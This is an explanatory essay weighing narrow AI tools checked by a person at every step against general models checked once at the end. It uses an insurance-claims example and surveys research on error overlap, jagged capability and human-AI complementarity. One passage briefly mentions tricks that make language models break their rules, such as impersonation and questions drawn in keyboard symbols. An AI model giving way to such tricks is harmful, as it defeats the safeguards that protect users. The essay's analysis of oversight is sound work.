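# Specialised AI with human oversight at each step, or general models: the arguments on both sides

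## The proposal, its terms and its premises

Organisations that use artificial intelligence have to decide how much of a job to give to one system and how often a person should review the results. One view in the economics of AI favours narrow systems, each doing one small task, with a person who checks each step's output before the next step starts. Its supporters argue that machines and people make different mistakes, so each can correct the other. Opponents expect general models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, to match or overtake narrow systems at the tasks those systems were built for. They also regard a person at every step as a cost, and sometimes as another source of error.

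### A claim in five steps

An insurer's claims desk shows what is at stake. A customer comes home to a burst pipe and sends in a form, some photographs and a plumber's invoice. The insurer then has five things to do:

1. Read the claim: turn the documents into text and work out what kind of claim it is.
2. Extract the facts: the policy number, the date of the loss, the damaged items and their prices.
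3. Check the policy: find out whether it was in force that day and whether it covers water damage.
4. Estimate the payout: value the items and subtract the part of the loss that the customer bears.
5. Draft the decision: write the letter that accepts or refuses the claim.

Under one arrangement, the insurer runs five narrow tools, and a claims handler checks each tool's output before the process continues. For example, the first tool transcribes the documents, and the handler compares the transcript with the originals. Under the other, a single general agent takes the whole file, works through all five steps and returns a draft letter with a sum in it. The handler checks the work once, at the end.

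Suppose the invoice gives a date as 03/08, meaning 3 August, and the AI records it as 8 March, two months before the policy began. In the first arrangement, the handler sees the invoice and the extracted date side by side, with very little else to look at. In the second, the policy check uses the wrong date and correctly finds no cover on 8 March. The handler then receives an internally consistent refusal and has to go back to the invoice to find the mistake. However, the first arrangement requires the handler to carry out five reviews of every claim, including claims with no errors.

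Real insurers mix the two. Allianz's Project Nemo, for example, has narrow components, as in the first arrangement, but involves a person only once, as in the second. *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes the system, which has run in Australia since July 2025 and handles claims of up to AUD 500 for food that spoils in a power cut. It has seven components, which Allianz calls agents. Six of them each do one task: planning the work, protecting data, verifying the cover, comparing the claim with weather records, checking for fraud and setting the payout. The seventh writes up the whole process for a human claims professional, who makes the payment decision. Allianz says the claim reaches this final review less than five minutes after the customer files it.

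### What counts as specialised

An AI system is specialised if its users can ask it to do only a small, stated set of tasks, whatever model runs inside it. A general model is a single model that people can ask to do a wide, open-ended range of tasks.

The first of these definitions is based on what the system offers. It is close to the one in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025), which counts a system as general if outside users can ask it to do many tasks. Size doesn't matter, so a model with trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a trained model) is still specialised if all it does for anyone is recommend content.

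Other writers classify a system by its underlying model. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, look at how developers build that model. For a task-specific system, developers start from a task, collect examples with the right answers attached, and train a model to reproduce those answers. For a general-purpose language model, they hide words in large amounts of text and train the model to fill them in, without aiming at a particular task. The model can then do many tasks for which nobody trained it. Wang and colleagues still count it as general if someone later fine-tunes it, which means training it further on examples of one task. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, say more bluntly that the distinction "must follow the model, not the wrapper".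 If a general model performs any step in a workflow, they would treat the whole workflow as general when assessing its safety.

The disagreement is easy to see in step 2 of the claims workflow. The insurer could train a small model on old claim forms with the correct entries marked. Or it could send each form to a general model behind the same screen, with a fixed instruction to return only six fields. The handler would notice no difference. Both tools are specialised by El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition, but the second is general by the other two definitions. Allianz is already working with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on custom agents for motor and health insurance claims, from document intake to processing.

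It can be unclear what counts as a single task. "Handle water-damage claims" could be one task or five. El-Mhamdi and colleagues raise a similar objection to definitions that count use cases: when a language model translates posts on a social network, its use could be "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next word". The problem seems to affect any definition that counts tasks, including theirs. Still, the definition by offer suits an argument about what work people hand over and what they get back to check. But how well anyone can know a tool's error rate depends on what is inside it, so for that question a tool like the second one needs to be described in full, as a specialised system with a general model inside.

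### Steps, checks and agents

A step is the smallest unit of a workflow that someone can do and check on its own. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also takes the step as its smallest unit of work, in a theory of when firms let AI run several steps in a row and verify only the last. Reading the claim is a step because a handler can compare a transcript with a scan without knowing anything about the policy. Estimating the payout might be three steps: pricing each item, allowing for wear and subtracting the customer's share. An insurer that splits it that way adds two checks. The amount of human work needed to check every step therefore depends on how finely the insurer divides the workflow.

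Oversight at each step means a person reviews the output of every step an AI performs before the next begins. An end check means a person reviews only the final output of several such steps.

The usual phrase, "human in the loop", covers both of these and more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to several traditions that have since merged. In aviation the person in the loop has to prevent harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential acts, and in machine learning the person supplies feedback for further training. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists positions a person can take within one piece of work, including approving a plan, confirming a transaction, stepping in during execution and inspecting the finished product. Each position gives the person different information. A handler who approves the agent's plan ("extract the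 facts, then check the policy") cannot catch the wrong date, because the agent has not extracted a date yet. Allianz applies the phrase to Nemo, where the person comes in at the end, so the phrase alone does not show which steps a person has looked at.

The term "agent" is even looser. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition and compares OpenAI's with Anthropic's. OpenAI's stresses independence, describing systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's stresses control, with a language model directing its own process and use of tools. Here, an agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web search or a database query, without waiting for approval at each one. The last property matters most for this argument. By this definition, the agent in Nemo is the whole run from intake to summary,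 and the seven components are its parts.

### Two halves, four combinations

The proposal joins two decisions that an organisation can take separately. One concerns scope, or what the system offers to do. The other concerns oversight, or how often a person looks. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make a similar separation. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement, and they hold that developers can choose this level whatever the agent is capable of. A very capable agent can consult its user before each action. One that can do nothing except call a calculator can run in the background all day with nobody watching. (Their usage is wider than the one above, since an agent that asks permission every time remains an agent for them, only one with little autonomy.)

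Some narrow tools have a human check on each decision, and others do not. Allianz's Insurance Copilot is about as close as a working insurer's tool comes to the full proposal. It has a small set of tasks and makes recommendations on claims, and the handler verifies the information and makes the final decision. An early medical example without such a check is IDx-DR, which examines images of the retina for signs of eye disease caused by diabetes. It was the first device that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, as Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* reported in 2018. The device either refers the patient to an eye-care professional or recommends another screening in twelve months. In German pet insurance, fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims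 in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, and the system passes a case to a human expert when it is uncertain.

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude, provides examples of a general model used with oversight at nearly every step and with a check at the end. Users can ask it for more or less anything a computer's command line can do. In the setting that Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* calls Manual, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and only reading goes ahead without a question. This is very close to oversight at each step. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a team at Adobe that works this way on the pricing and promotional pages of its website, where engineers check the work at the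 end by reviewing pull requests, which are complete sets of proposed code changes. The user can switch between the two settings with a keystroke, and the model and the range of tasks can stay the same.

The proposal recommends the first of these four combinations, narrow scope with a check at each step. Many of the people whose work supports it argue for only one half of it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue for narrow scope, as did Eric Drexler when he modelled advanced AI as a collection of separate services. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight, which differs from requiring a check after every step.

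### The argument as five premises

Put as an argument, the proposal rests on five premises.

1. AI errors differ from human errors. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that institutions have long experience of guarding against the human kind: casinos rotate their dealers because people who do one task for too long start to slip. They want new safeguards for the AI kind, and they would confine AI decision-making to applications that suit its actual abilities. On the claims desk, a handler might skip a line late in the afternoon, while a tool might misread one date format in every file at any hour.

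2. Where errors differ, a person and an AI together can beat either alone. Suppose the handler and the extraction tool each get 10 claims in 100 wrong. If they are different claims, then at least one of the two is right on all 100, and a pair that always knew whom to believe would make no errors. If they are the same 10 claims, one of the two is right on only 90, and choosing between their answers gains nothing.

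3. People do catch AI errors when they check. The second premise concerns what a pair could achieve. This one concerns what a handler actually does with the invoice in one window and the extracted date in the other.

4. Checking every step is worth its cost. The insurer pays for five reviews of each claim. They have to save more in wrong payments, wrong refusals and rework than the handlers' time costs, and they also have to do better on that reckoning than a single review at the end.

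5. Narrow scope makes errors easier to know, test and check. Relins and Birks argue that when developers fix the task in advance, they can calculate an error rate and identify the cases in which the system fails. Wang and colleagues describe what evaluators can expect of tests on task-specific systems: a clear target, coverage of the intended uses, and results that a second evaluator can reproduce. Relins and Birks add a point about the reviewer. Someone who receives a risk score has to decide whether it makes sense in a context that they know and the tool does not. Someone who receives several pages of fluent analysis may have to do the analysis again to find out whether it is right.

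The first four premises concern oversight, and none of them mentions scope. A person could accept all four and still use a general model, approving its actions one at a time. The fifth, taken alone, would support a narrow device that nobody checks. The proposal therefore needs all of them. The only link between the two groups is that the fifth premise, if true, makes the third more likely, because a handler can check one date more easily than a finished letter.

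Critics of narrow scope argue that general models will match and then overtake specialised systems at the tasks they were built for. They also object to oversight at each step, arguing that less supervised systems are faster and cheaper, so firms that use them will take business from firms that pay someone to check every step.

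## How AI errors differ from human errors

Schneier and Sanders made the best-known case for the first premise in a January 2025 IEEE Spectrum essay, which contains no measurements. They start with familiar features of human mistakes. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, and the mistakes cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. Mistakes become more common when people are tired or distracted. People also tend to warn others about their weaknesses, and someone who is bad at calculus will often say so.

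They argue that a language model's mistakes give a checker far fewer clues. The mistakes occur seemingly at random across all subjects, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats. It also sounds just as confident when it is wrong. That makes it risky to rely on a model for long problems. A model may show that it understands what makes a product profitable, but a business also has to be sure "it won't forget what money is". On the claims desk, a tool that has valued a hundred soaked carpets sensibly might subtract the customer's share twice on the next one, with no sign of hesitation.

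The essay also lists similarities between the two kinds of error. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, just as they change people's answers to opinion polls. Models lean towards familiar names, such as "America", when the right answer is a more obscure place, which may be a version of the human habit of saying the first thing that comes to mind. Some models lose track of facts in the middle of a long document, as readers do. People use some of the same tricks on each other that get a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else. Other tricks, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of keyboard symbols, would never fool a person.

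Schneier and Sanders therefore expect some human safeguards to carry over, and they propose others that people would not tolerate. One is to ask a model the same question many times in different words and combine the answers. This should help with errors that depend on the wording, but not with consistent ones, such as always reading 03/08 as 8 March when it means 3 August.

### Three senses of "different"

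An AI tool and a person can differ in how often they make errors, which items they get wrong, and how harmful or easy to recognise their errors are. If the extraction tool gets 3 claims in 100 wrong and the handler gets 10 wrong, the tool is more accurate, but those figures don't show whether the handler would have got the tool's 3 right.

The case for human oversight at each step depends on the person and the AI tool making mistakes on different items. A handler who would have misread the same invoice cannot correct the tool's mistake, however odd or costly it is.

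The difference in kind between AI and human errors can help or hurt. If the tool values a carpet at the price of a house, anyone who looks will notice. But a handler who learned the job by checking colleagues' work looks where colleagues slip, such as in long columns of figures or files from late on a Friday. A tool may add up every column correctly and then insert an item that is not on the invoice. The handler is then looking in the wrong place, and the usual signs of doubt, such as a crossing-out or a query in the margin, are missing. So the strangeness that Schneier and Sanders describe could increase what a person and an AI might achieve together, while making the errors harder for the person to find.

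### Measuring the overlap

Simple agreement is a poor measure of whether two judges fail on the same items, because two accurate judges agree most of the time anyway. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic used in medicine and the social sciences to compare raters. They applied it to whether each judge's answer was right or wrong, and called the result error consistency.

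Suppose the handler and the tool separately judge the same 1,000 claims. Each gets 100 wrong, and 40 of those are the same claims.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Handler wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

They are both right or both wrong on 880 claims, so the observed overlap is 0.88. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, the expected overlap would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess possible:

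(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 0 means that the two judges share as many errors as chance would produce, and 1 means that they get exactly the same claims wrong. A negative kappa means that they share fewer errors than chance would produce. With these error rates, kappa can't fall below −0.11, its value when the judges never get the same claim wrong, so 0 is close to the best case. In the table, the handler would have been right on 60 of the tool's 100 errors. At a kappa of 0, the handler would have been right on 90 of them.

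Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with image-recognition networks. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Many of the pictures were outlines, silhouettes, or objects with the shape of one thing and the surface texture of another. On the pictures that mixed shape and texture, kappa averaged 0.331 between two people and was 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. At the error rates in the table, a kappa of 0.331 would mean about 40 shared errors and a kappa of 0.068 about 16, compared with 10 expected by chance.

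More accurate networks did not make more human-like errors on these pictures. AlexNet, a network from 2012, had a kappa of 0.080 with people. On silhouettes, the more accurate networks did make more human-like errors. The networks' errors were far more similar to each other's than to people's, with a kappa as high as 0.793 between networks. This matters when one model checks another, because both may make the same errors.

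These results support the premise well, but only for image classifiers, and mostly on pictures chosen to be unusual. An extraction tool built on a language model could share more or fewer of a handler's errors, and a kappa measured on pictures doesn't show which.

### Where people expect an AI to fail

A person overseeing an AI could check its work more closely where they knew it was likely to go wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people form predictably wrong expectations of AI because they assume that it finds the same tasks hard as humans do. If it fails at something easy, they conclude that it is bad at everything, and if it succeeds at something hard, they conclude that it is good at everything. These inferences are reasonable about a colleague but can be badly wrong about an AI, which may fail at something easy and still do well overall. In lab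 experiments, this habit distorted people's beliefs and could lead them to decide poorly whether to use the AI. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, people lost more trust in it and were less willing to use it afterwards when its unhelpful answers were further from what a person would expect to hear, even though those answers revealed no more about its quality than other unhelpful ones.

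The same habit appears in a safety setting. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants in three experiments watched image sequences of people near railway tracks and rated an AI that had to highlight everyone in view. A miss lowered the rating by about 30 points even when the person was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when a human would have spotted the person easily. The extra penalty makes sense if missing an easily visible person indicates how well the system performs in other cases, but for an AI it may not.

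Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a second question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. The changes they did make were regular enough that a small language model trained on the survey answers could predict them fairly well.

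The researchers then used this small model in place of people and measured how well its predictions matched the actual answers of eight language models, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, for a user willing to rely on a model when its chance of being right is above 50%, but lowest, at 0.379, for a user who requires 99%.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The ranking of the eight models is weak evidence for this, because even the best scored only 0.392 at the 99% setting. The low scores of all eight seem more important. Almost all the weight at that setting falls on questions the model got wrong, so a score just under 0.4 means that the simulated people still gave the model roughly a 60% chance of being right on those questions.

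Llama-2 70B, the largest open model in the test, worked out where one football player would end up after a series of position swaps, but failed on an almost identical question about another player. People who saw the first answer had raised their estimate of the model's chance of getting the second right.

Vafa and colleagues also show how a better model can do worse when people use it. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model can do more, but a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem will give it all their calculus problems, including the single-variable ones it gets wrong, while the first model's user will use it only for arithmetic.

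All of these language models are old, and users may have learned since then. If the finding still holds, though, it favours checking every step over letting handlers check only the steps that look risky, because they would judge the risk poorly. It also suggests that a handler who checks everything will pay least attention to the items that look too easy for the model to get wrong.

### Uneven ability across similar tasks

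Researchers often call this unevenness "jagged" intelligence, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has used. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats it as an information problem in which users usually know roughly how good a system is on average but not how good it is at the task at hand. The paper cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

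His model places all tasks along a line. The AI knows the right answer at certain points, scattered at random, and estimates the answers in between. The truth between two known points wanders unpredictably, so the estimate is least reliable in the middle of a gap. For a task at position x, between known points at a and b, the expected squared error is

(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

This is zero at either end of the gap, and it averages one-sixth of the gap's length.

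Gans illustrates the consequence with a bridge that alternates between safe spans of 2 metres and dangerous spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the journey on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users likewise encounter an AI's gaps more often than a count of them would suggest. In the full model, with known points at an average density of λ, the average gap is 1/λ long, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The user's expected error is then 1/(3λ), twice the figure based on the average gap.

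Making the AI bigger corresponds to raising λ, the density of known points. If λ doubles, the spans shrink to 1 metre and 4 metres and the expected error halves, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while test scores improve. A user who can see the gaps gains much more, because they can rely on the AI over the short spans and do the rest themselves. Learning from experience where the gaps are is slow when tasks vary in many ways at once.

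The doubling depends on tasks falling evenly along the line, but most of an insurer's claims are common types, such as burst pipes and stolen bicycles, and an AI has probably seen many examples of those. A handler may therefore meet fewer gaps than the model implies, with more of them in unusual claims. The model also covers only where one judge fails, not where the other does. If the AI's gaps are in subjects that people rarely write about, handlers may know little about them too.

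Still, Gans's model helps with a weakness in Schneier and Sanders's 2025 essay, which describes AI errors as evenly spread. In the model, errors cluster around gaps that the user can't see, so they look random. An insurer that recorded every correction could begin to map those gaps.

### Shared errors in forecasting

The clearest evidence against the premise that AI errors differ from human errors comes from forecasting. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026), a conference paper from July, compared human and AI errors on two sets of predictions. The first set included 7,383 human forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. The second consisted of predicted results for 43 social science survey experiments. People's errors correlated with GPT-5's at 0.963 on the first set and with the smaller GPT-5-mini's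 at 0.216 on the second. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly.

The sign of the correlation between an AI's errors and a user's own matters when the user doesn't know how good the AI is. A user who knew exactly how the AI's predictions relate to the truth could benefit from any new information in them. A user who is unsure can still be certain of a benefit if the AI's errors tend to run opposite to their own. If the errors tend to run the same way, a benefit is guaranteed only if the AI is informative enough, and the user's own judgement poor enough, to make up for the overlap.

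The researchers tried to change the correlation by instructing the models to predict and correct human errors, to reason differently from a human forecaster, or to work without the background information. Only one of twelve combinations of instruction and task produced a negative correlation. For the survey experiments, telling the model to give an unreasonable, contrarian prediction moved the correlation from 0.216 to −0.338. This made GPT-5-mini's own predictions less accurate, but combining them with people's predictions gave a slightly better forecast than using people's predictions alone. The same instruction on ForecastBench only lowered the correlation to 0.498, and asking GPT-5 to correct for human error raised it to 0.995.

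The figure of 0.963 probably overstates how alike the two forecasters are, because each error is the signed difference between a forecast and the outcome, and both forecasters face the same outcome. If two people each pick a random number between 40% and 60% for events that happen half the time, their guesses are unrelated. But both guesses are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors correlate at about 0.99. The accuracy figures for ForecastBench are also puzzling. The average squared error was 0.514 for people and 0.451 for GPT-5, while a forecaster who answered 50% every time could score no worse than 0.25. The figure of 0.216 from the survey experiments seems safer to rely on, and it suggests a mild overlap.

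Forecasting is also a hard case for the premise, because nobody has the answer yet and everyone misses the same surprises. A handler checking an extracted date can find the answer on the invoice. Estimating what it will cost to dry out a house is closer to forecasting, since the handler and the tool have the same photographs, which don't show what is behind the wall. An insurer could therefore find that its handlers' and tools' errors hardly overlap at step 2 but overlap a good deal at step 4.

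### Whether the 2025 description still fits

None of these measurements used a model released in the second half of 2026. Vafa and colleagues published their survey in 2024, and the models that Byun and Wilder tested, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, date from 2025. We therefore have to rely partly on inference to judge whether errors are still as scattered as Schneier and Sanders described.

Some of the newer evidence describes errors with a more human pattern. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists several kinds of unevenness from recent research. One is a collapse in performance as problems become more complex, which resembles a person at the edge of their knowledge. Others do not resemble human errors, such as larger models sometimes doing worse than smaller ones, and more computation spent on reasoning sometimes lowering accuracy. Calling AI errors "random" was probably always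 too strong. "Hard for people to predict" has better support, from the lab experiments on people's beliefs and the survey of expectations, though only for older models.

How much human checks catch depends largely on which errors disappear first as models improve. In Gans's model, all the gaps shrink in proportion, so errors become rarer but stay just as scattered. Developers, however, have good reason to start with the embarrassing failures that any person would have avoided. If they succeed, more of the remaining errors will involve smudged invoices, ambiguous dates and oddly worded policies, where handlers struggle too. The overlap between AI and human errors would then rise as the error rate fell, and each check would catch less because there would be fewer errors to find and handlers would miss a larger share of them.

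An insurer can measure the overlap for one of its own tools by having the tool and handlers judge the same claims separately, establishing the right answers afterwards, and filling in the four cells of the table. The more accurate the tool, the more claims this takes. A tool that is wrong on one claim in 100 makes only about ten errors in 1,000 claims, which is too few to estimate with much confidence what share of such claims a handler would have got right.

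## When a person and an AI together beat either alone

A handler and a tool together may do no better than the tool alone, even when at least one of them is right on nearly every claim, because someone has to know which answer to trust. Testing the second premise therefore means measuring how much a perfect combination of the two would gain and how much of that gain real combinations achieve.

### Opportunity, risk and the oracle

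*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms to describe what happens when a person's answer replaces the AI's. Opportunity is the share of items on which the AI is wrong and the person, judging alone, is right, so the replacement corrects an error. Risk is the share on which the AI is right and the person is wrong, so the replacement creates one. In the earlier table of 1,000 claims, the handler would have corrected 60 of the tool's errors and spoiled 60 of its right answers. Opportunity and risk were both 6%, so an insurer that always preferred the handler's answer would have gained no accuracy.

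Shi and colleagues compare real combinations with an imaginary judge, the oracle, that picks a right answer whenever the person or the AI has given one. The oracle fails only when both are wrong, so there are two ways to write its accuracy:

oracle accuracy = AI accuracy + opportunity = human accuracy + risk

The oracle is therefore more accurate than the AI by the opportunity, and more accurate than the person by the risk. Its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of these amounts. On the 1,000 claims, the oracle would score 96%, compared with 90% for either the handler or the tool alone.

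Opportunity is a subset of the AI's errors, so it can't exceed the AI's error rate. If a tool gets 1 claim in 100 wrong, even a person who corrects every error can improve on it by at most 1 claim in 100. Better models therefore leave less for a person to add, even if the person's errors are unrelated to the model's.

Risk does not shrink in the same way. Suppose that tool works beside a handler who gets 10 claims in 100 wrong, and that their errors are unrelated. The handler is right and the tool wrong in 0.9% of claims (the opportunity), while the tool is right and the handler wrong in 9.9% (the risk). When only one of them is right, it is therefore the tool eleven times out of twelve. If the handler's answer is used in half of those cases, the results will be much worse than the tool's alone.

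The oracle is an upper limit only when the task is to choose between two finished answers. Two uncertain judgements can sometimes support a conclusion that neither would justify alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. An alarm from one of them, taken alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment, but two independent alarms raise the chance to 83.1%. Similarly, in an insurer's fraud check, a weak warning from the tool and a weak suspicion from the handler might together justify a closer look.

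### What overlapping errors cost

If an AI is wrong on 10% of items, a person is wrong on 20%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of items. The person is right on the other 8% that the AI gets wrong, so working together could lower the AI's error rate by at most 8 percentage points.

If their errors tend to fall on the same items, the share on which both are wrong rises to

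0.1 × 0.2 + φ × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.02 + 0.12φ

φ (phi) is the ordinary correlation between whether the AI was wrong on each item and whether the person was. It equals the kappa of the previous section when the person and the AI have the same error rate. Shi and colleagues measured a φ of 0.41 between people and language models, which is enough to remove more than half of the opportunity.

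| Error correlation (φ) | Both wrong | Opportunity | Risk | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 8% | 18% | 98% |
| 0.41 | 6.9% | 3.1% | 13.1% | 93.1% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

In the last row, the person gets wrong every item that the AI gets wrong, plus an equal number that the AI gets right. The AI alone therefore does as well as the oracle.

Suppose developers halve the AI's error rate to 5%. If φ stays at 0.41, the opportunity falls from 3.1% to about 0.4%. If instead the person is still right on the same share of the AI's errors, about 31%, the opportunity falls only to 1.5%. The lower figure is the better estimate if developers first fix the errors that any person would have avoided, as they have good reason to do.

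### How close in skill the two have to be

An insurer that wants a second opinion can pair a handler with a model, but it could also use two models or two handlers. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) asked when the mixed pair beats both alternatives. They distorted 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise and asked 145 people to sort them into 16 categories and rate their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same pictures. A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence of two judges at a time, human or network.

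The networks' confidence had a correlation of about 0.4 with people's, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. These figures describe the judges' underlying confidence in each label, so they can't go into the table above. Under the researchers' formula, when a person and a network are equally good, the mixed pair outperforms two people or two networks if its correlation is lower than theirs, and 0.4 is well below both.

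The advantage of pairing a person with an AI soon disappears once they differ in skill. Steyvers and colleagues found that mixed pairs did better only within a "relatively narrow band" of differences in accuracy. Adding AlexNet, the weakest network, to a person did not always help as much as adding a second person. Even if the person's and network's judgements were completely uncorrelated, the formula would limit how far apart in accuracy they could be for the pair to keep its advantage.

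Inside the band, though, the less accurate partner still helped. Adding a network that was less accurate than the person could help more than adding another person, and adding a person could improve on the results of a network that was already more accurate than any individual. Mixed pairs did better when their answers were combined using both judges' confidence and a correction for the categories that each tended to confuse. With this information, they scored 93.3% on the least distorted pictures and 74.8% on the most distorted, compared with 89.5% and 63.6% without any of it.

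### When the person counts the same evidence twice

The statistical model in that experiment took into account how closely the judges' opinions were related, but a handler who reads a tool's recommendation usually doesn't know how closely it is related to their own opinion. In a theory of this problem by Amin and colleagues, a person and an AI each see some of the clues about an unknown quantity, such as the cost of drying out a house. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the handler and the tool both work from the same four photographs, their agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right, but the handler may treat it as an independent second opinion, an error economists call correlation neglect.

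Each judge has a precision, which is higher when their estimates fall closer to the truth. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows before looking at the case, τ_H for the person's and τ_A for the AI's, and T for the sum of the three. When a person neglects the overlap, the expected squared error of their final estimate is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is the error they would make if the evidence were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap, which grows with λ.

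Amin and colleagues compare this with the error of the person alone, 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and of the AI alone, 1/(τ₀ + τ_A). If the person already knows more than half of the AI's clues, a weak AI makes the person's estimates worse. The AI helps only when its precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). Above some higher precision, the AI does better without the person, so the two together beat either alone only between those two points.

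Here are the limits for three amounts of overlap, when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1:

| Share of the AI's clues the person already has | AI precision at which it starts to help | AI precision above which it does best alone |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Any | 1.55 |
| 67% | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| 85% | No useful range | 1.00 |

At an overlap of 67%, the AI is worth consulting only if it is at least about two-thirds as precise as the person, and once it is 10% more precise than the person, it should replace them. At an overlap of 85%, the two should never work together in this way.

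The upper limit arises because the person misjudges how much the AI's clues overlap with their own. Someone who knew the exact overlap would always improve on the AI, however good it became. The limit also disappears if there is no overlap. A loss adjuster who has felt the damp behind a skirting board knows something that the photographs don't show. The theory therefore gives a clearer reason to involve the adjuster than to involve a handler who looks at the same files as the tool.

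Amin and colleagues conclude that AI will eventually do better alone if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This conclusion relies on the overlap staying roughly constant as the AI improves. They derive that by assuming that each new model draws more clues at random from the same pool. Giving the AI a new source, such as readings from a moisture sensor, could increase or reduce the overlap.

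### From the 2024 review to the tests of 2026

Many experiments compare people who have AI advice with people who don't. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, this is an easy test when the AI is more accurate than the person, because people can pass it by always following the advice. Passing it therefore doesn't show that the person is needed. A harder test is whether people with AI advice also do better than the AI alone.

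*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two, though it did better than people alone. It tended to beat both when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Most of the experiments used earlier systems, but the pattern is a bad sign for human checks as models improve.

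Studies that collect human and AI judgements separately and then combine them have had more favourable results. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found that mixed groups of physicians and language models gave the most accurate diagnoses of short written cases. An algorithm weighs the independent answers, so nobody has to decide whether to accept an AI's advice.

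Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried something similar on 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering general and scientific knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. For each question, they took the most common of 20 answers from GPT-5-mini and collected three to five answers from people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions. A rule that chose between them according to their confidence scored 69.3% on the test questions, against 68.9% for the AI alone.

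That gain of 0.4 points is a small part of what an oracle would have achieved, for two reasons. The people were much less accurate than the AI, at 49.9%, so risk had to exceed opportunity by about 19 points, and the AI was right in most disagreements. GPT-5-mini was also about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed human help.

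Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where its confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. With 122 test questions, that lead amounts to less than one question. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct answers the AI had suggested. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

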